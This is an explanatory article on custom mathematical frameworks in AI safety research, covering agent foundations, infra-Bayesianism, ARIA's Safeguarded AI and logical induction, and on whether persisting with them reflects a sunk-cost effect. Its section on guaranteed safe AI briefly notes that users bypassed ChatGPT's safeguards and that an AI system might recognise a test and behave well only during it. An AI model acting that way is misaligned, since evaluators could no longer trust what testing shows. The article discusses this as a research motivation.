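# Custom mathematical frameworks in AI safety research: learning costs, sunk costs and the decision to abandon them

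## Agent foundations, guaranteed safe AI and their mathematics

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including systems that may one day be more capable than the people who build them. Much of the field is experimental, with researchers testing models, attacking them to find faults, and studying what happens inside them. A smaller part is mathematical, and a few groups in it came to think that the mathematics they needed did not exist, so they began developing it.

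Such a group produces a framework, a connected body of definitions, notation and theorems that researchers use to state further work. A custom framework is built for a single research programme and has few other users. Frameworks can be more or less custom, since a programme may add its own layer to mathematics that thousands of people already know.

The main examples of custom mathematical frameworks in AI safety come from two lines of work. Researchers in agent foundations try to describe reasoning and goal-directed agents mathematically, as groundwork for aligning AI, which means making its goals fit human ones. Researchers in guaranteed safe AI look for numerical safety guarantees for particular systems, an approach closer to aircraft certification.

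### Agent foundations and MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was the main home of agent foundations in the 2010s. By its own account, MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and at first wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had decided that aligning such an AI would be a problem in its own right, and most of the research shifted to alignment. The institute took its present name in 2013 and concentrated on foundational mathematics from then until 2018. Its mission, as quoted on EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page, was to develop "formal tools for the clean design and analysis" of general-purpose AI. According to the same page, MIRI had received over $14.7 million from one funder, Open Philanthropy,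 by July 2022. MIRI now works mainly on public outreach and policy.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain why agent foundations needed new mathematics. Alexei is playing a video game. He stands outside the game, can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and can alter her own workings, for better or worse. Existing theories of rational action describe Alexei, but a real AI system is in Emmy's position because it runs on hardware that is part of the world.

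The best theory of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Demski and Garrabrant accept this because they want a theory for understanding, and an abstract model can help with that even if it can't be run. They do object that AIXI has to be far bigger than the world it learns about, which makes it a poor guide to agents that are smaller than their worlds. Researchers are still studying the problem. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to turn the commonly alleged failures into theorems about a variant of AIXI.

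### Learning from evidence, and where it breaks

The theory of Alexei rests on probability. A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1; for a fair die, each face gets 1/6. A prior is a distribution over hypotheses before any evidence comes in. Bayesian updating revises it by Bayes' law,

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)},$$

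where $h$ is a hypothesis and $e$ the evidence. Suppose a drawer holds one fair coin and one with heads on both sides, and someone takes a coin out without looking. The prior is 1/2 for each. One toss that lands heads raises the probability of the two-headed coin to 2/3, three heads in a row raise it to 8/9, and a single tails drops it to zero.

The two coins make up the hypothesis class, the set of possibilities the learner considers. Realizability is the assumption that the truth is in that set. If the coin is bent and lands heads 70% of the time, the assumption fails. Eventually a tails turns up, and the learner becomes certain that the coin is fair and keeps predicting heads at 50% forever.

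A bigger hypothesis class helps less than one might hope. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, describes a learner that allows for every possible bias of a coin and starts by treating them all as equally likely. After $n$ tosses with $k$ heads, it gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ on the next toss. If the tosses come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the learner gives tails about 65% after 15 tosses, and the next 16 are all heads. After 31 tosses it gives heads 67%, and the next 32 are all tails. The pattern is simple, but no coin with a fixed bias produces it, and more data never helps the learner predict it.

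Theorists measure such failures with regret, which is how much worse a learner does than it would have done by following the best policy for the true hypothesis. Suppose one slot machine pays £1 on 60% of pulls and another on 40%, and a gambler doesn't know which is which. The best policy is to play the better machine every time. A gambler who tries each machine ten times and then settles on the better one loses an average of 20p on each of the ten pulls of the worse machine, so the regret is £2. A regret bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on this loss. Since regret is defined relative to a true hypothesis, the usual bounds assume that the learner's hypothesis class contains it.

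Demski and Garrabrant point out that even without realizability, a Bayesian learner's predictions never fall far behind those of any hypothesis in its class. If the prior gave a hypothesis probability $\pi(h)$, the learner's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most $\log(1/\pi(h))$, where loss depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. For a prior of 1/8 that is three bits, however long the sequence runs. The learner facing the doubling runs therefore does nearly as well as the best fixed-bias coin, but its predictions are still poor because no fixed-bias coin predicts those runs well. The guarantee also covers only prediction. Without realizability, beliefs can swing back and forth for ever and estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, and the existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well all assume realizability.

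Emmy can't meet that assumption in any straightforward way, because an exact model of her world would have to contain an exact model of her. Knowing herself well causes a different problem. Suppose she is choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note, and already knows for certain that she will take the ten. Taking the five then has probability zero. Since the probability of $B$ given $A$ is $P(A \text{ and } B)/P(A)$, the expected value of taking the five is 0/0, and ordinary probability gives her no way to work out what would happen if she took it. Agent foundations researchers hoped new mathematics would fill gaps like these.

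### Guaranteed safe AI and ARIA

Guaranteed safe AI grew out of concerns about testing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defined the approach in a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. Their example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated over several months and whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and a better theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. The comparison makes the proposal look a little easier than it is, since an AI system acts among people, who are harder to model than bridges. They accept that it may not be possible to build a model of human behaviour that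 is both accurate and easy to interpret.

Their alternative has three parts: a world model, which formally describes how a system and its surroundings behave; a specification, which formally states which behaviours are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, given the world model. One of their examples is a service that makes DNA to order. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the specification requires the service to refuse sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin. The verifier must show that the risk from any sequence the service accepts stays under a conservative bound.

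A proof of safety "given the world model" applies to the real world only if the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proof of safety over $n$ steps supports a real-world confidence of only $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that is about 37%, even if the proof is flawless. The approach therefore needs very good world models and a language to write them in.

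The largest effort to build that language is a programme backed by £59 million of public money from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) and described on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA, which its *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible* calls a "UK R&D funding agency", expects many of its projects to miss their targets. David Dalrymple, the position paper's first author, designed the programme and led it at first. Nora Ammann, a co-author, now directs it.

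### Proofs, programs and ways of joining models

A formal proof is a chain of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. From "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4", one rule gives "12 is even". Because the rules are mechanical, a computer can check every step. Checking a proof is also usually far easier than finding one. Discovering that 8,051 is not prime takes some searching, but anyone shown the product 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. That product is a small certificate, a mathematical object that is easy to check and settles the claim. Dalrymple and colleagues rely heavily on this difference between finding and checking. An AI system that nobody trusts could search for the proof, as long as people trust the checker, which may need only a few hundred lines of code.

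Formal verification applies this to programs and machines. For example, a program can remove the minus sign from a number by returning $x$ if $x$ is zero or more, and $-x$ otherwise. A computer that stores numbers in 32 bits can hold −2,147,483,648 but not 2,147,483,648, so on typical hardware the program returns that negative number unchanged. A million random tests would almost certainly miss that one input out of more than four billion. A proof has to cover every input, so it would expose the error if it described the computer's arithmetic. A proof about ordinary whole numbers would succeed but be wrong about the machine, which is the world-model problem again.

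Formal verification has worked on real systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann cites a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the project, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attack by testers, on a helicopter and elsewhere. She adds that proof work has scaled badly with system size.

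One response, which uses category theory, is to verify the parts and then combine the results. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018) describes a category as a collection of objects, a collection of arrows between them, and a rule for combining any chain of arrows into a single arrow. How the chain is grouped doesn't affect the result. For example, the objects could be dates of birth, ages and ticket prices. One arrow turns a date of birth into an age, another turns an age into a price, and together they turn a date of birth into a price. The second arrow can't be applied directly to a date of birth, because it starts from ages.

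That bookkeeping matters more when combining whole models. The mathematician John Baez told Wolchover (2026), in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, that ordinary modelling software stores "35" without recording whether it means dollars, people or doses of a drug. He and his collaborators wrote StockFlow, a program that lets specialists build parts of an epidemic model separately and then join them. Its use has not yet spread among epidemiologists.

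Checking the parts of a system separately can give the wrong answer about the whole. Fong and Spivak use an example with three points, which one can picture as sites on a power grid. One network links the first site to the second, and another links the second to the third. Neither network connects the first site to the third, but the two combined do. Someone who checked each network separately and recorded only "not connected" would miss this connection. Avoiding the error requires mathematics that keeps track of the information such a check discards.

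### Three custom frameworks

Logical induction is the earliest of the three frameworks. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, all at MIRI, gave a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as a claim about a distant digit of π. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. They called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

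Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, followed with infra-Bayesianism in 2020. Kosoy was a MIRI research associate when Filan (2021) interviewed her. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and acting for agents whose hypothesis class does not include the truth. It replaces the single probability distribution with a more general object.

The mathematics of Safeguarded AI dates from April 2024, when ARIA opened its first call for theorists, with up to £3.5 million for the first year according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* notice. Ammann says the programme aims to create a common language for modelling systems that mix software, physics and chance, and it is trying to do so with category theory.

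The people involved say that all of this takes effort to learn. Diffractor and Vanessa warned readers of *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that they would have to learn "a tower of novel concepts". Two years later, Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022) offered practice problems in *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* after hearing that the work was "quite a formidable body" to get through. Amar Hadzihasanovic, a category theorist on the ARIA programme, told Wolchover that when he and his colleagues offer outsiders a better way to build their models, the outsiders ask how long it will take: "It's a big investment before you can reap the benefits."

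The effort of learning the mathematics may make people slower to give it up, and may keep others from joining the work or checking it. If few outsiders can check a framework, the decision to continue is left to people who have already spent years on it and have the most to lose by stopping. They may continue because of the effort they have already put in, which economists and psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. But they also know the work best, and the skill they took years to acquire can make further progress easier for them than for anyone else. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show whether researchers are swayed by past effort or have good reason to expect results.

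## Sunk cost, switching cost and knowledge tied to one framework

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has spent and cannot recover. If a funder has paid the first half of a grant and can still withhold the second, only the first half is sunk. Anyone who has worked on a project has sunk costs, but they show the sunk-cost effect only if they continue because of those costs rather than because of what they can still gain.

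A switching cost is what a researcher would have to give up in future to move to other work, such as a year spent learning a new field with little to show for it, and it is a good reason to stay. It is higher for people with a lot of framework-specific knowledge, meaning skill that is useful inside one framework but not much use outside it. A category theorist who leaves ARIA's programme keeps the category theory but gets little further use from the programme's own definitions. The years of study are sunk whether the researcher stays or leaves, but the resulting knowledge is still useful for as long as the researcher stays, and it is easy to disregard that knowledge by mistake when disregarding the sunk years.

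### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has spent two years on a custom framework and now produces 1.0 units of value a year in it. Another field takes one year to learn, during which the researcher produces nothing, and then yields 1.3 units a year. With five years left, staying gives 5.0 and switching gives 4 × 1.3 = 5.2, so the researcher should switch. With three years left, staying gives 3.0 and switching only 2.6. The options tie when the number of years left, $T$, satisfies

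$$1.0 \times T = 1.3 \times (T - 1),$$

which gives $T = 1.3/0.3$, or about 4.3 years.

The two years already spent appear nowhere in this sum. They matter only through what they left behind, since without them the researcher couldn't produce 1.0 a year starting tomorrow. A newcomer who needs two years to learn the same framework faces different numbers:

| Years left | Insider stays in the framework | Newcomer learns the framework | Either learns the other field |
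|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 10.4 |

With three years left, the insider should stay and the newcomer should keep away. A better test for sunk-cost thinking than the popular one, which asks whether one would start the project today, is to ask whether someone who had the same knowledge without having worked to acquire it would continue. An insider can answer "no" to the popular question and still be right to continue, because starting today would mean starting without the knowledge.

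The better choice in this example also depends on the time horizon. A researcher who expects AI to outdo human theorists within three years has a reason to stay with the current framework that someone planning a twenty-year career does not. But a researcher who lives on three-year grants and never looks past the end of the current one can lose by staying. Staying yields more over each grant, 3.0 against 2.6, yet after three grants the total is 9.0, when switching at the start would have given 10.4. Past effort plays no part in this loss, so longer grants would do more to prevent it than a warning about sunk costs.

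Real researchers don't know these numbers. Much of a theoretical framework's value may come from a small chance of a large result. If that result would be worth 50 units and could arrive within five years, a 12% chance of it is worth 6.0, more than the 5.2 from switching, but an 8% chance is worth only 4.0. Two honest people could easily disagree by that much about unfinished mathematics.

### Experiments on the sunk-cost effect

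The best-known field evidence comes from *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), in which Arkes and Blumer randomly varied the price for the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre. Some paid the full $15, while others got $2 or $7 off, supposedly as part of a promotion. The experimenters excluded six buyers who had come as couples and counted the ticket stubs of the other 54. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Because the prices had been assigned at random, Arkes and Blumer attributed the difference to the money already spent.

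The result is weaker than its fame suggests. The group averages for the last five plays were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and did not differ significantly. Price had no significant effect across the whole season either. The differences in the first half pass the usual 5% threshold only on one-tailed tests, which require predicting the direction of a difference in advance.

A second experiment, a questionnaire, comes closer to a research project. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The $10 million project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last tenth of the budget anyway. Another group heard about the same rival but had spent nothing, and only 10 of 60 would put $1 million into starting. When the experimenters asked new groups to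 estimate the plane's chance of financial success, those with money already in the project said 41% on average and the others 34%.

That gap in the estimates is the more worrying finding for theorists. Suppose past effort inflated the researcher's view of the framework in the same proportion, so that a true yield of 1.0 a year looked like 1.2. With five years left, staying would seem to be worth 6.0, against 5.2 for switching. The researcher would compare future gains, as textbooks advise, and still wrongly decide to stay. Training may not help much, since students who had taken economics courses showed the effect as strongly as the rest.

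Later tests have given mixed results. *Tuition Fees and Sunk-cost Effects*, by Ketel, Linde and colleagues, reports a field experiment much like the theatre one, which gave random discounts to students who signed up for extra tutorials. In the full sample, they found no evidence that students who paid more attended more or did better. An earlier version, *Tuition Fees as a Commitment Device* (2014), did find an effect on attendance among the 45% of students whose answers to hypothetical questions suggested they were prone to the sunk-cost effect. This subgroup result is weaker evidence than a full-sample result would be, but it is quite plausible that people differ in how prone they are to the effect.

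Theorists mostly invest time, and the evidence on sunk-cost effects is less settled for time than for money. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated three studies from 2001 with 821 Americans recruited online. In one, participants chose between two projects, and some had already put time or money into one of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original effect was 0.32 for money and 0.02 for time, while the repeat found 0.23 for money and 0.32 for time. In another, about theatre and concert tickets, time again had a smaller effect than money, but the gap was narrower than in 2001. For effort with no money involved, FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments* lists a 2010 paper whose author tried three times to reproduce an earlier effect and failed each time.

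These studies make it likely that past effort influences some theorists, but they don't show how many, or how strongly. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers who thought about an imaginary plane or a cheap ticket for a few minutes. A theorist has years to think, and has a salary and a reputation at stake, which could strengthen the influence of past effort or give good reasons for staying that look just like it. Organisations may differ too. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing examples are usually organisational, and that forces such as competition probably explain them better than psychology does. If so, the laboratory studies are a poor guide to how a research institute or a funder behaves.

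### What happens when researchers change fields

Mathematicians are a closer comparison than theatre-goers, and the collapse of the Soviet Union created something like an experiment on them. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated afterwards, about a third of them to the United States. Many worked in fields that had been especially popular in the Soviet Union, such as differential equations. Americans in those fields suddenly had many more competitors and many more people to learn from. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, used publication records from 1940 to 2009 to test whether the Americans moved into or out of those fields.

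Americans whose first paper was in one of the ten main Soviet fields moved out of those fields after the influx of Soviet mathematicians. Their chance of writing each later paper outside them rose from 30–35% before the influx to about 50% by 2005. Their chance of leaving their starting area rose about 12 percentage points more than it did for Americans who had started elsewhere. The émigrés had also changed the prospects of people who stayed. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) found that the total output of the Americans already in the profession shrank. But crowding in America can't be the whole explanation for the moves, because mathematicians in other countries, where the influx was smaller on average, made a similar move of about 9 points. Borjas and Doran roughly estimate that the American influx accounts for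 about 7.5 points.

Changing fields slowed publication. Before the influx, a mathematician working steadily in the Soviet-style fields published about every 0.8 years, but took 2.3 years to publish a first paper outside them. After the influx, that first paper took 5.1 years. Borjas and Doran suggest that congestion contributed to the increase, because many people were trying to enter the same new areas at once. These figures leave out the worst outcomes because they exclude mathematicians who changed fields and never published again.

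In their model, a mathematician moves only if the other field, minus the cost of moving, offers more than the present one. As in the worked example, past effort plays no part in the comparison. Senior researchers may also stay in a field for reasons other than the sunk-cost effect. Mathematicians with at least ten years' experience were less likely than younger ones to respond by trying a new area, and the most prolific 1% hardly moved at all. These mathematicians had put the most work into their fields, but Borjas and Doran think it more likely that the best ones stayed because they gained the most from their new colleagues. Their evidence is that prolific mathematicians lost less time than others when they did change fields, so high moving costs don't explain why they stayed.

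This carries over only partly to AI safety, because the Americans were leaving crowded fields for other established ones that had journals and jobs. Hardly anyone works on a custom framework, so its researchers have few colleagues to learn from if they stay. If they leave, they may have to explain several years of work that the new field can't easily judge.

Hill and colleagues studied a much wider range of moves in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. This penalty supports the idea that switching costs are real and go beyond the learning period. In the worked example, it would mean that the 1.3 units a year might start lower and take time to reach that level. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review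 of the paper under its earlier title, raises several concerns, including that the paper under-explores the benefits of pivoting, that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result, and that fields might have been a better measure than the journals it relies on.

The penalty is hard to apply to a handful of theorists, mainly because it is an average. It is based on comparing moves of different sizes across science, while a theorist has to compare one move with staying in one framework, which may be close to a breakthrough or may have nothing more to offer. Impact is also an awkward measure here because work in a custom framework has few potential readers, so neglect by other researchers is little evidence of whether the work will help make AI safe.

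### The case for honouring past effort

Some philosophers reject the economists' rule, assumed so far, that past costs should not count. The central paper, Thomas Kelly's *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), starts from the idea that later actions can change what earlier ones amounted to. If other people made sacrifices for a valuable project and can no longer complete it, someone who finishes it "redeems" their efforts, as Kelly puts it in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes. A person can want those efforts not to have been in vain without mistakenly thinking that the costs can be recovered. A researcher who inherits a framework from departed colleagues might well feel this way.

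The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, replied that Kelly needs a fuller account of which past actions deserve redeeming. In his example, the Boston Red Sox kept fielding a baseball player with a $5 million salary long after he had stopped hitting, and the extra games redeemed nothing. Similarly, another year's work on a framework that is going to fail only adds to the wasted effort. So even someone who accepts Kelly's argument has to estimate the chance of success first. The wish to redeem past work can reasonably decide between two options with similar prospects, but it can't justify choosing an option with poor prospects.

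Ryan Doody's *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* defends honouring sunk costs on the basis of how people appear to others and to themselves. Someone honours sunk costs if they choose one option but would have chosen another had they not sunk the costs, all else being equal. For example, someone who paid $100 for an opera ticket may make themselves go on a night when they would have stayed in if they had found the ticket in the street. They would feel much less pressure to go if a careless clerk had given them the ticket instead of a $100 note, even though the money would be just as lost. Doody concludes that people mind having chosen a course that turned out worse than another they could have taken, which he calls "diachronic misfortune". Going to the opera lets the ticket buyer tell a story in which the purchase made sense. He thinks it is reasonable for people to care about such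 stories because they depend on being seen as good teammates.

Doody raises the worry that this is a bait-and-switch. A good reputation is a future benefit, so a person who continues in order to protect it may not be acting on past costs. A further problem in AI safety is that the story benefits only the person who tells it. A funder who is paying for safer AI gains nothing when a researcher disguises a bad bet, and doesn't learn that the bet was bad. A related defence, which Marginal Revolution attributes to the philosopher Robert Nozick, is that people who always follow through will be more careful about what they start. That helps with choosing the next project but does little for someone already partway through one. Weatherson compares such strategies to throwing one's steering wheel out of the window in a game of Chicken, which works until circumstances change.

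Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, takes a position between Kelly's and the economists'. He agrees that honouring a truly sunk cost is irrational, but he counts a past investment as sunk only if nothing one does now or later can make a noteworthy difference to its value. Money spent on a concert ticket is sunk in this sense, but nine years of campaigning may not be. He imagines a biologist who wins a campaign against a company's cattle feed, after which the company offers her a job that would undo her success. It seems reasonable for her to count that against the job, even if she would be equally happy and well equipped there.

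By this standard, the effort spent on a theorist's early papers is not wholly sunk as long as the framework could still succeed. But Kauppinen is writing about what is good for the person who made the investment. His argument may give a theorist a personal reason to continue, but it gives the funder a reason only if the funder also cares how the theorist's life turns out.

A more practical defence treats past investment as evidence. The LessWrong post *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence* points out that people who invested heavily in something presumably thought it valuable at the time, and may have known things that everyone has since forgotten. This could matter to a new grant officer who inherits a portfolio of mathematics, but it matters less when the original researchers can still explain their reasons. The size of the investment also reflects what people hoped for when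 they made it, so what they have learned since is more current evidence.

### Signs that would tell the two apart

Several observations would shift the odds between the sunk-cost effect and reasonable persistence.

1. Did the researcher say in advance what would count as failure? Someone who wrote down two years ago which result would justify going on, and by when, has given colleagues something to check. One missed date means little in mathematics. A run of missed dates that never lowers the researcher's estimate of success is much more suspicious.

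2. Does the decision respond when the prospects change? If AI tools cut the time to learn the other field from a year to three months, the break-even horizon in the worked example falls from 4.3 years to about 1.1. The same tools may speed up work inside the framework too, so staying could still be right. But a researcher who is weighing future gains would at least redo the sum.

3. What do people do who know the framework but didn't choose it? Arkes and Blumer cite a 1976 experiment in which business students who felt responsible for a failed investment put more money into it than students whose earlier choice had succeeded. Their own support for the role of personal involvement was only moderate. Still, if a new director learns the mathematics and then drops it while its founders carry on, that counts against the founders' judgement. If the director continues, it counts in their favour,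 though less so if the organisation picked someone who already liked the approach.

4. How good were the insiders' earlier forecasts? Insiders may be more optimistic than outsiders because they have invested more or because they know more, and the gap alone can't show which. Dated predictions about particular theorems or applications can, once enough of them have come due.

5. Has the goal moved to fit the results? Marginal Revolution reports an observation by the philosopher Gilbert Harman that people often adopt new ends, "carefully tailored" so that their past efforts turn out to have been useful. Research does sometimes succeed at something nobody was aiming for. One check is whether people with no stake in the framework wanted the new goal before the framework turned out to serve it.

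6. Does the work include tests that the framework could fail? A researcher who expects success has every reason to try the cheapest decisive problem early, because a failure there would save years. Choosing only problems that extend the theory, when a harder test is available, protects the past investment from bad news.

7. What reasons do people give? When the US Congress debated a half-built waterway in 1981, one senator said that ending a project after $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Few researchers would put it so baldly, and Arkes and Blumer allow that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives. Talk is the easiest of these signs to observe and the easiest to fake, so it deserves the least weight.

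## Logical induction

Whether a framework is worth keeping depends first on what it can do. Logical induction is the easiest of the three to judge by this standard, because Garrabrant and colleagues addressed a clear problem, how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved, and proved that they had solved much of it.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

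Someone who knows what program a computer is running may still be unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss they didn't see, so they have to look at the coin. Or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which they haven't had time to calculate but could settle just by thinking for longer.

Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Under one of its laws, if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. If the digit is even, then "the digit is even" is a mathematical truth, and in logic a mathematical truth follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone who obeys the law must therefore be as sure that the digit is even as that 1 + 1 = 2. The laws describe a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that logic allows, a condition philosophers call logical omniscience.

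The usual argument for those laws has the same fault. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended them with Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money however things turn out. Someone who thinks rain 60% likely and no rain 60% likely will pay $1.20 for two tickets, one worth $1 if it rains and the other worth $1 if it doesn't, and is sure to lose 20 cents. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit of π can also take money without risk from someone who hasn't, which shows only that the bookmaker did more arithmetic. The philosopher Ian Hacking was already looking for a weaker test in 1967.

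No program can obey the laws of probability in full. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study a standard way of assigning probabilities that gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. They show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. When they weaken the requirements in the most natural way, a formula can define the probabilities, but a program still can't compute them. A more realistic aim is a program whose probabilities are imperfect every day but obey the laws in the limit.

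### A price for every sentence

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the all-knowing bookmaker with a crowd of limited ones. They write claims such as "the millionth digit of π is a 7" as sentences, which are strings of symbols in a formal language for arithmetic. On each day $n$, a program gives every sentence $\varphi$ a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1. A share in $\varphi$ pays one dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The market is the sequence of daily price lists.

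A second program, the deductive process, publishes more theorems each day. In the standard example, its list on day $n$ contains every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Every theorem appears eventually, but some take an extremely long time, and the goal is to price them correctly well before they appear.

A trader is also a program. On day $n$ it takes in the prices so far and outputs orders to buy or sell shares at that day's prices. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps on day $n$ never exceeds some fixed polynomial such as $n^3 + 5$. Its orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

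A trader can profit from inconsistent prices without knowing whether $\varphi$ is true. If a share in $\varphi$ costs 40 cents and a share in "not not-$\varphi$" costs 50, the trader can buy the first and sell the second, making 10 cents whether $\varphi$ is true or false.

Valuing a trader's shares is harder, because on any given day most sentences are still unsettled. The definition therefore considers every plausible world, which is any way of marking sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If $T_i$ stands for the trades of day $i$ and $\mathbb{W}$ for a plausible world, the trader's possible net worths over all time form the set

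$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\}.$$

A trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning the trader risks a limited sum for unlimited potential gains.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's worst position comes on day 9, when it has spent $4.50 on shares that might still be worthless. On day 10 it owns ten shares worth $1 each, for a profit of $5. Every later day adds another 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market.

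A trader can even profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. Suppose "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" is a theorem, but neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$ can be proved or refuted on its own. Ten shares in $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten in $\psi$ at 30 cents cost five dollars. Once the theorem appears, at least one of $\varphi$ and $\psi$ is true in every plausible world, so the twenty shares are worth at least ten dollars.

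The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

### Digits of π that nobody can compute in time

Suppose the $n$th sentence in a list says that a certain digit of π is a 7, and that this digit is so far along in π that nobody could compute it by day $n$. Suppose also that no efficient method predicts such digits better than chance, which mathematicians generally believe but have not proved. Then about a tenth of the sentences are true.

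If the market prices 1,000 of these sentences at 0.05, a trader who buys one share in each pays $50. About 100 of the sentences turn out true, within ten or so, and the trader collects about $100. This suggests that the price should move towards 0.1. That conclusion follows from the theorem, but this argument for it has two gaps to fix.

A profit of $50 is finite, and the criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so a market can misprice 1,000 sentences, or any other finite number, and still satisfy it. If a trader kept buying every day, unsettled shares would pile up because each digit takes longer to compute than the last, and the trader's losses would have no limit in the world where all those shares are worthless.

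The trader in the proof buys one share at a time and waits for the deductive process to settle it before buying the next. Each share costs 5 cents and pays 10 on average. An unlucky start can lose the trader only a finite amount, and its profit grows without limit if it can keep buying forever. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the price can be 0.05 or lower on only finitely many of the days when these sentences come up. The same argument works for any other fixed price below 0.1, such as 0.09, and a similar argument with a trader that sells shares works for any fixed price above 0.1. The price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ therefore approaches 0.1. Later, when the digit is known, that sentence's price goes to 0 or 1.

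### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also showed that the definition can be satisfied by giving an algorithm that produces a logical inductor. The algorithm begins by listing all the efficient traders. No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm uses the standard method of pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and cutting the program off when its time runs out. A program that has not produced a valid order by then doesn't trade that day. The resulting list includes every efficient trader.

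Next, the algorithm caps losses. For each trader and each whole-dollar budget $b$, it makes a version of the trader whose orders shrink whenever they could take its net worth below $-b$ in some plausible world. If a trader would never lose that much, the cap changes nothing.

The algorithm then combines all these versions into one large trader, the trading firm, and gives trader number $k$ with budget $b$ the weight $2^{-k-b}$. The most that the whole firm can lose is

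$$\sum_{k \ge 1}\sum_{b \ge 1} b \cdot 2^{-k-b} = 2$$

dollars. But if any single trader on the list could make unlimited profits, so could the firm, because a millionth of an unlimited profit is still unlimited. The algorithm therefore has to keep only one trader from exploiting the market.

To do so, it looks for prices at which the firm can't profit. A rule can raise the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, stopping at 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, if the rule is continuous, it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either places no order for a sentence, buys it for a full dollar or sells it for nothing, and none of these can make a profit.

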